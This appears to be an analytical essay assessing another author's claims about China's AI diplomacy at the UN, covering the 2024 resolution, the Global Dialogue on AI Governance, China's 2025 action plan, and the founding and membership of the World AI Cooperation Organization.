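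Basu is wrong that "a core Group of Friends" of eighty countries and UN entities tabled the July resolution, because the group did not exist yet. Wang proposed it on 25 September 2024, almost three months after the resolution, and it first met on 3 December, according to the United Nations' *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2024). According to Fu, China tabled the resolution "together with the core group" of supportive states and "after that" set up the Group of Friends with Zambia, so Basu could have confused the two groups.

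China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* reported that representatives of more than 80 other countries, including the United States, Britain and France, attended the group's first meeting. The figure of eighty measures attendance at that meeting rather than membership in a bloc. Four months later, China and Zambia were still sending out questionnaires asking what UN members expected of the group.

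China won the resolution with a broad and partly Western list of co-sponsors, and afterwards created a group to keep the subject under discussion. The mistake matters because, in Basu's version, China already had a coalition of eighty that could carry its texts through the Assembly. The actual sequence still fits Basu's wider point that China builds informal bodies around the UN, but it is much weaker evidence of how many governments would follow China on a contested text.

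### Legitimacy, exports and censorship

Basu's phrase "two sides of the same coin" pairs a claim about legitimacy with one about material power. Wang's speech is better evidence for the claim about legitimacy than the resolution is. Wang said that using one's own values as the "sole criterion for judgment" only creates divisions, and that the world has one system and one set of rules, with the UN at its core. If governments accept this, they have less reason to judge one another's AI rules by liberal standards, and a state that censors chatbots can defend itself more easily. But many governments want this latitude anyway. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that many of them stressed sovereignty in their own speeches on AI in 2025. Basu also names no government that changed its rules after a Chinese workshop,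 so it is hard to tell whether China is changing these countries' views or expressing views they already held.

The claim about material power is easier to support. For *Token diplomacy*, published by the news site Semafor, Capelouto (2026) watched Chinese officials and executives in Geneva pitch open-source AI to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere. They were at a gathering of the Group of Friends of Global Governance, a separate Chinese-led group with a confusingly similar name. This use of a diplomatic event to promote Chinese technology closely matches what Basu describes. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls the popularity of Chinese open-source tools a rare opportunity to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

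How much leverage this gives Beijing depends on the technology. A country that runs on Huawei's networks needs Huawei for parts and upgrades. Most of the models on offer are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines, and the developer cannot take a downloaded copy back. In June 2026, by contrast, Washington abruptly put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, disrupting foreign companies and governments that relied on them. Countries could still come to depend on Chinese cloud services, chips and later versions of the models.

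Some of China's existing customers are also hedging. Chinese firms built Tanzania's national fiber network with Chinese state loans, but the head of Tanzania's ICT commission told Capelouto that local startups would be able to use either Chinese or American systems to build on the country's own AI model. Cameroon is piloting a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe.

As an example of continuing control, Basu writes that any language model from a Chinese company "might automatically censor" content such as support for the right to protest, wherever it runs. The evidence from 2026 supports a narrower claim, that some bias stays in a model when it is used elsewhere. Capelouto points to studies which found that Chinese open models frame sensitive topics in line with Beijing. Capelouto also cites a red team, a group that probes systems for flaws, which found Chinese views on Taiwan's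 chip industry in the answers of an assistant based on DeepSeek.

These restrictions do not apply uniformly abroad, however. Samm Sacks, a China analyst whom Capelouto cites, notes that some Chinese models used abroad will answer questions that might be blocked in China, and that users can change the restrictions because the weights are open. Basu is therefore right to say "might," but "regardless of where the model was deployed" is too sweeping. A ministry with good engineers can test and retrain a model, but one that uses it as supplied, perhaps after a short training course, probably won't. A slanted answer about Taiwan is also harder to notice than a refusal. The example is most convincing for the countries with the least technical capacity, which are the ones China's program is meant for.

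### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum where all member states discuss the subject, began as a proposal from a UN advisory body, not from China. In September 2024 the body proposed a regular policy dialogue and a scientific panel, and governments committed to both that month in the Global Digital Compact. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations over the details, according to CSIS, and the General Assembly approved the dialogue and the panel by consensus in August 2025.

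The United States had turned against the idea of the Dialogue by the time the UN launched it on 25 September 2025. The day before, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation". The United States stayed away from the launch, although Microsoft and Meta took part.

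China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the same Security Council meeting that norms and standards should come from international consensus. He condemned "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls. Chinese representatives also warned against letting AI governance become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". CSIS finds China's position broadly consistent with its statements at Bletchley and its work on the 2024 resolution, but finds the American position a sharp break with the recent past.

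The Trump administration hopes to influence how other countries use AI by having them adopt American technology, and American standards along with it. At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the aim was for the world to use "the American AI stack", from the chips up. This is close to the strategy that Basu attributes to China before its pivot.

The first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), the scientific panel presented a report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, which 40 independent experts had written in three months. At the AI for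 Good summit, the UN's technology fair in Geneva that week, Capelouto saw a "massive" Chinese delegation and no Trump administration officials.

The main political product was an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia released on 8 September. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence". According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first two are that AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity as well as gain access, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits. Both are close to what China has argued since 2023, but also to the American resolution of March 2024. The protection of children and human rights was another recurring theme. The next session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs will have the harder job of finding common understandings on priorities.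 The basic difficulty, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, is that including every country makes the forum legitimate but also pulls the results toward the lowest common denominator.

### Whether China can control the UN

Basu writes that China supports these processes because it "increasingly believes it can control" the UN. He quotes no Chinese official or document for this belief. His evidence is China's support for the UN's work on AI, which has simpler explanations. Developing countries hold most of the seats in the General Assembly, China gets credit there for speaking on their behalf, and it is not a member of the G7. CSIS says China prefers the UN because it offers a chance to weaken American leadership and gain soft power, which requires influence but far less than control.

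The record since 2024 doesn't look like control either. China accepted human rights language and dropped its own language on sovereignty so that a resolution could pass by consensus. Other countries negotiated the terms of the Global Dialogue and chaired its first session. Consensus lets any government, including China, block what it dislikes. Basu's claim would be more convincing if China began to win contested votes on AI over Western opposition, or if the Dialogue's co-chairs adopted Chinese wording that the Assembly had previously left out.

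Wong and Fedasiuk are more critical than Basu and focus on technical rules. They argue that Chinese regulators have so far treated model safety "first and foremost through the lens of regime security". One of their examples is a safety benchmark from a think tank under China's industry ministry, which grades models on "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty and major national policies. If foreign regulators adopted such tests, American companies would have to choose between censoring their models and losing the market. Wong and Fedasiuk allow that China's diplomacy may be more performance than substance, but think it would still improve Beijing's reputation.

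The 2024 resolution contains no technical rules, so it cannot do this by itself, but there are precedents elsewhere in the UN. Capelouto reports that Chinese firms helped shape UN standards for facial recognition and surveillance, which many developing countries then adopted, and that Beijing led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving. Standards bodies get far less attention than the General Assembly, and companies have to build products to the specifications these bodies set. Wong and Fedasiuk are therefore probably right to worry more about standards than about declarations. They recommend that Washington take part in UN work on AI and shape it, which the Trump administration had refused to do at the Dialogue's launch.

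In September 2026, Stewart Patrick, who directs Carnegie's program on global order, and Scott Singer considered whether the UN can govern AI at all. The announcement for *Global Guardrails for Agentic AI* (Patrick, Singer and Velasco 2026), an online discussion about AI systems that act on their own, lists two obstacles. The United States and China are rivals for dominance of the technology, and competing private companies hold most of the capabilities. The announcement leaves open what the UN can realistically achieve, though Singer had already argued that Washington and Beijing must lay the foundation.

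These obstacles limit China too. Even if Beijing could steer the Global Dialogue, it could not use the forum to impose binding rules on the American companies that build many of the strongest models. It has also shown no wish to accept such rules from the UN for Chinese companies.

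## The 2025 action plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

At the UN, China needs the agreement of governments it did not choose. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed an action plan and an organization of China's own, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), to make AI governance "open, inclusive and equitable", according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The plan does not mention WAICO, and ten months later Basu still found the organization's functions unclear. He nevertheless made several predictions about it, some of which can be checked against events since July 2026.

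### Thirteen points and no deadlines

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) is an appeal to all countries, and most of its sentences begin with "we need to", "we support" or "we encourage". Four of its thirteen points promote AI in general, urging governments to seize its opportunities, cooperate on innovation, bring it into industry and farming, and use it in public services such as health care and education.

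The points on infrastructure and data are somewhat more specific. The Chinese government wants faster construction of clean power, networks, computing capacity and data centers, a "unified computing power standard system", and common standards for AI's energy and water use. It favors a lawful and free flow of data and suggests exploring a global platform for sharing it. A separate point supports cross-border open-source communities and the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources", a qualifier that leaves each government free to decide what to withhold.

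On safety, the plan repeats the 2023 Initiative's proposal for tiered, risk-based testing and adds information-sharing, emergency response and systems for tracing misuse. It omits the Initiative's sentence about keeping AI under human control, and the closest substitute is a reference to "controllability" in the preamble. The omission somewhat weakens the case for reading that sentence as evidence of concern about advanced AI, although Xi repeated the sentence in Shanghai a year later.

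The point on developing countries calls for "leading countries in AI" to build infrastructure and laboratories with them, train their people and set up "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Mutual recognition normally means that one country accepts another's test results. This could matter a good deal because Chinese safety tests have often covered political content. A country that accepted a Chinese certificate would rely on Chinese judgments about what to test, even if it never copied a Chinese law.

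Only two of the plan's points name organizations. The point on standards mentions the International Telecommunication Union and two other international standards bodies, and stresses the role of industry. The point on the UN supports the UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. This support is the closest the plan comes to a measurable step. Both bodies now exist, though neither was China's idea. The plan has no budget, quantities or deadlines, and it doesn't assign tasks to particular governments.

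Like the Initiative, the plan endorses "multi-stakeholder" governance but seems to leave the decisions to governments. It has companies and researchers hold dialogues and exchange good practice, while its point on the UN calls for a "multilateral" system that respects national sovereignty.

### The American plan and the American withdrawal

The White House had released America's AI Action Plan three days earlier. The plan covers innovation, AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, according to *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai. The two governments agree on more than their rhetoric suggests, since both want more data centers and wider use of AI. The main difference is that Beijing offers other countries help and a voice in institutions, while Washington offers them American technology.

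Basu complains that the diplomacy in the American plan amounts to "counter[ing] Chinese influence in international governance bodies" and has no agenda of its own. This is a little unfair, because getting the world to adopt American chips, models and standards is an agenda, and Basu himself describes it. But it gives other governments no role in writing rules, which is why he thinks it leaves China an opening.

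As evidence for the opening, he cites the American withdrawal from cyber diplomacy, including staff cuts at the State Department and exits from two international coalitions. He adds that civil society groups that used State Department money to counter Chinese proposals on norms and standards are now short of resources. He writes that Chinese companies, academics and government-organized "nongovernmental" organizations are filling the void, though he gives no examples.

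The dates fit WAICO better than they fit China's earlier initiatives, which predate Trump's return to office. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the priority was to win the AI race and that safety concerns were a hindrance. Li proposed WAICO five months later. But the United States left the two coalitions only around the start of 2026, so those exits could at most have helped China recruit members for a body it had already announced.

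Even that is uncertain. More cyber diplomats at the State Department would hardly have kept Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran out of WAICO. The argument is more plausible for Indonesia, Brazil or Kenya, but there is another explanation for them. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Veronika Blablová suggests that China may look like the more predictable partner after Washington's abrupt changes of policy on foreign access to Anthropic's models. Governments with that worry want a reliable supply of technology, and a better-funded American presence in norm-setting bodies would have done little to reassure them.

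### Who signed

Of the 29 founding signatories, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers to the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, and Russia sent a presidential deputy chief of staff, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Brazil sent Esther Dweck, its minister for management and innovation in public services, whom Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) shows at the ceremony.

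Eight more states signed two weeks later. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names the people who signed, six of whom were diplomats posted in China. The table follows the list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, which lists Russia under Asia.

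| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
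| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By 9 November there was a 38th. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave that figure without naming the newcomer, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

No member of the G7 or the European Union is on SESEC's list. India's absence probably matters more to China, because India is the largest developing country and every other full member of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization signed. Egypt, Nigeria, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and all of Oceania are also missing. China did better in Southeast Asia, where seven of ASEAN's eleven members signed. All six sponsors of the 2015 code of conduct for information security are on the list, so China has kept its old partners on internet sovereignty while adding new ones.

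WAICO's 29 original signatories make up 15 percent of the UN's 193 members, and 38 make up just under 20 percent. China's 2024 resolution had more than 140 co-sponsors, or at least 72 percent, so WAICO has attracted roughly a quarter as many governments. The comparison somewhat understates China's success, because joining an organization is a bigger step than co-sponsoring a nonbinding text that the United States also supported. But it shows how much of the earlier support depended on the resolution being harmless.

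SESEC also cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 listed members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. Ordinary population figures put their share of the world's population closer to 40 percent, and China accounts for more than a third of the members' combined population.

### What they signed

WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organization outside the UN system, open to any state. According to SESEC's summary of the agreement, a Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and create subsidiary bodies and working groups. WAICO's three priorities are building capacity, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a grouping of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonizing technical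 standards among WAICO's main functions.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that WAICO can impose rules on its members or inspect their AI systems, so its influence would have to come from money, training, technology and standards that members choose to adopt.

The summaries also omit how the Council votes, who funds the organization, and how many ratifications the agreement needs to take effect. Blablová likewise notes that little is known about the funding. These terms would be a better indication of how much control China has than the organization's stated aims. Brazil or Indonesia could block a text that goes too far for them if the Council decides by consensus, but their membership would restrain Beijing much less if it decides by majority and China provides most of the funding.

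China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026 (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026), and Guo said China was the first to do so. Russia's government accepted it later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China (Kazakov, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026). Guo described the organization as still in preparation. The Chinese government already calls all 38 states founding members, but a signature that still needs ratification only states intent, and the government that signed can quietly let it lapse.

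### Basu's predictions

Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the institutions China proposed. That was fair at the time but out of date within two months. More than two dozen developing countries have now signed, including large democracies with other options, such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa.

The 38 signatories are still a minority. Even if all of them counted as developing countries, which Russia and Serbia do not, they would equal only 28 percent of the G77's membership. Basu's observation that China had yet to win "wholesale buy-in" remains true.

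He also thought developing countries were unlikely to align themselves fully with China's state-centric norms, and signing the agreement does not show that they have. It commits members to the UN Charter, respect for sovereignty, and safe and fair AI, which a government can support without wanting to censor chatbots. Several members seem to want mainly technology. Cambodia's prime minister used the Shanghai conference to ask for broader access to advanced models and computing power, according to an AI-generated summary from Caixin Global. Better evidence of alignment would be a member rewriting its AI law along Chinese lines, or adopting a test for political content, after working with WAICO.

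Basu expected China to use WAICO to extend its network of AI cooperation centers. The network is set to grow, but Xi promised the new regional centers on behalf of China rather than WAICO, and the groupings they will serve have many members outside WAICO. Blablová calls WAICO an "institutionalized container" for things China already does bilaterally, which is close to what Basu predicted but less impressive. In an early sign that WAICO could develop its own network, Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office for Central Asia, according to Caixin Global's summary.

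Basu's most important prediction was that China would use WAICO to build a preliminary consensus and then coordinate positions at the UN. Other analysts expect the same. Blablová writes of a "standing constituency" for China's positions there, and Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, another of the CEIAS experts, thinks members could promote Chinese approaches in more influential forums. These forecasts are largely untested because WAICO is not yet running. The Global Dialogue's session in New York in May 2027 will be an early test. A joint WAICO submission there, or a draft resolution that its members sponsor together, would support Basu's prediction. If Brazil and Kenya spoke mainly for themselves or their own regions, that would count against it.

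China also faces a trade-off between size and unity. If every member voted in the General Assembly, 38 states would need 59 more to win, so China has good reason to recruit. A Chinese official said privately that China plans to expand the membership greatly, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). But each new member with its own views makes it harder to agree on anything specific, and China had to drop its language on sovereignty to get consensus at the UN in 2024.

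### Defenders and critics

The Fudan report makes the Chinese case for WAICO. It argues that a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data, models and influence over standards, while developing countries risk remaining suppliers of data who follow rules set by others. Export controls and technology alliances narrow their choices further. The Fudan scholars therefore see WAICO as a platform for the Global South that could make governance fairer.

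Much of this is correct, and critics of China often overlook it. But the report also sets a standard that China does not clearly meet. It says cooperation should go beyond equipment sales, access to platforms and short-term training, and should avoid creating "new forms of technological dependency". China's most concrete promise so far is its offer of training and seminar places. The report's example of a "sovereign" AI system, in Malaysia, runs on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models. Open models give Malaysia more freedom than a closed service would, but the country would still depend on China for the next generation of chips.

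The report also notes that BRICS leaders have rejected "fragmentation and duplication" in AI governance and want the UN at the center. China and several other BRICS members have since founded WAICO, a separate organization with overlapping aims. Beijing says WAICO will support the UN, and Secretary-General António Guterres appeared to accept this when he attended the signing and welcomed the organization.

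Guterres's welcome gives WAICO some legitimacy, but it is weak evidence of how the organization will behave. He was speaking as a guest at a Chinese conference, and Chinese state media reported the remarks. He also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua. That is a criticism of American dominance, but it would apply equally to a WAICO that China ran with a few close partners.

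Caster's critical account is the most useful because he explains how influence might work. An organization that convenes governments, trains officials and sets technical standards can gradually change what counts as good practice without replacing any existing forum. He worries that China will promote the more state-centric parts of the UN system at the expense of those where civil society has a say. He calls Serbia's membership a "wake-up call" for Europe and advises watching which countries join next. Georgia had signed four days before his comment appeared, and both Serbia and Georgia have applied to join the European Union. Caster nevertheless considers China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far.

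The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive*, from an Australian think tank, goes further and warns that China's rules would "pay no heed" to human or political rights. This is too strong as a description of the texts, since China's 2024 resolution repeated the UN's general commitment to human rights. It is more plausible as a prediction about practice, given how China regulates speech at home. The article also expresses doubt that China will succeed, citing the treaty against weapons in space that China and Russia proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014, which drew little support. The parallel is not very close, because a ban on space weapons would achieve little without the United States, whereas WAICO can offer training and technology to whoever joins.

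That offer's continued appeal will depend largely on Chinese AI companies. Chatham House argues that Beijing's bid to write rules would gain little support without China's popular open-weight models. In the CEIAS collection, Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, doubts that those models can pay for themselves. Because anyone can run them, nobody can charge much for them, and Chinese developers may run short of the money they need to keep up.

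The Chinese government could also weaken the offer by stopping foreigners from downloading model weights, which officials have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The action plan's exception for sensitive technology would allow this, but WAICO's members would lose the part of the offer that leaves them most independent of China.
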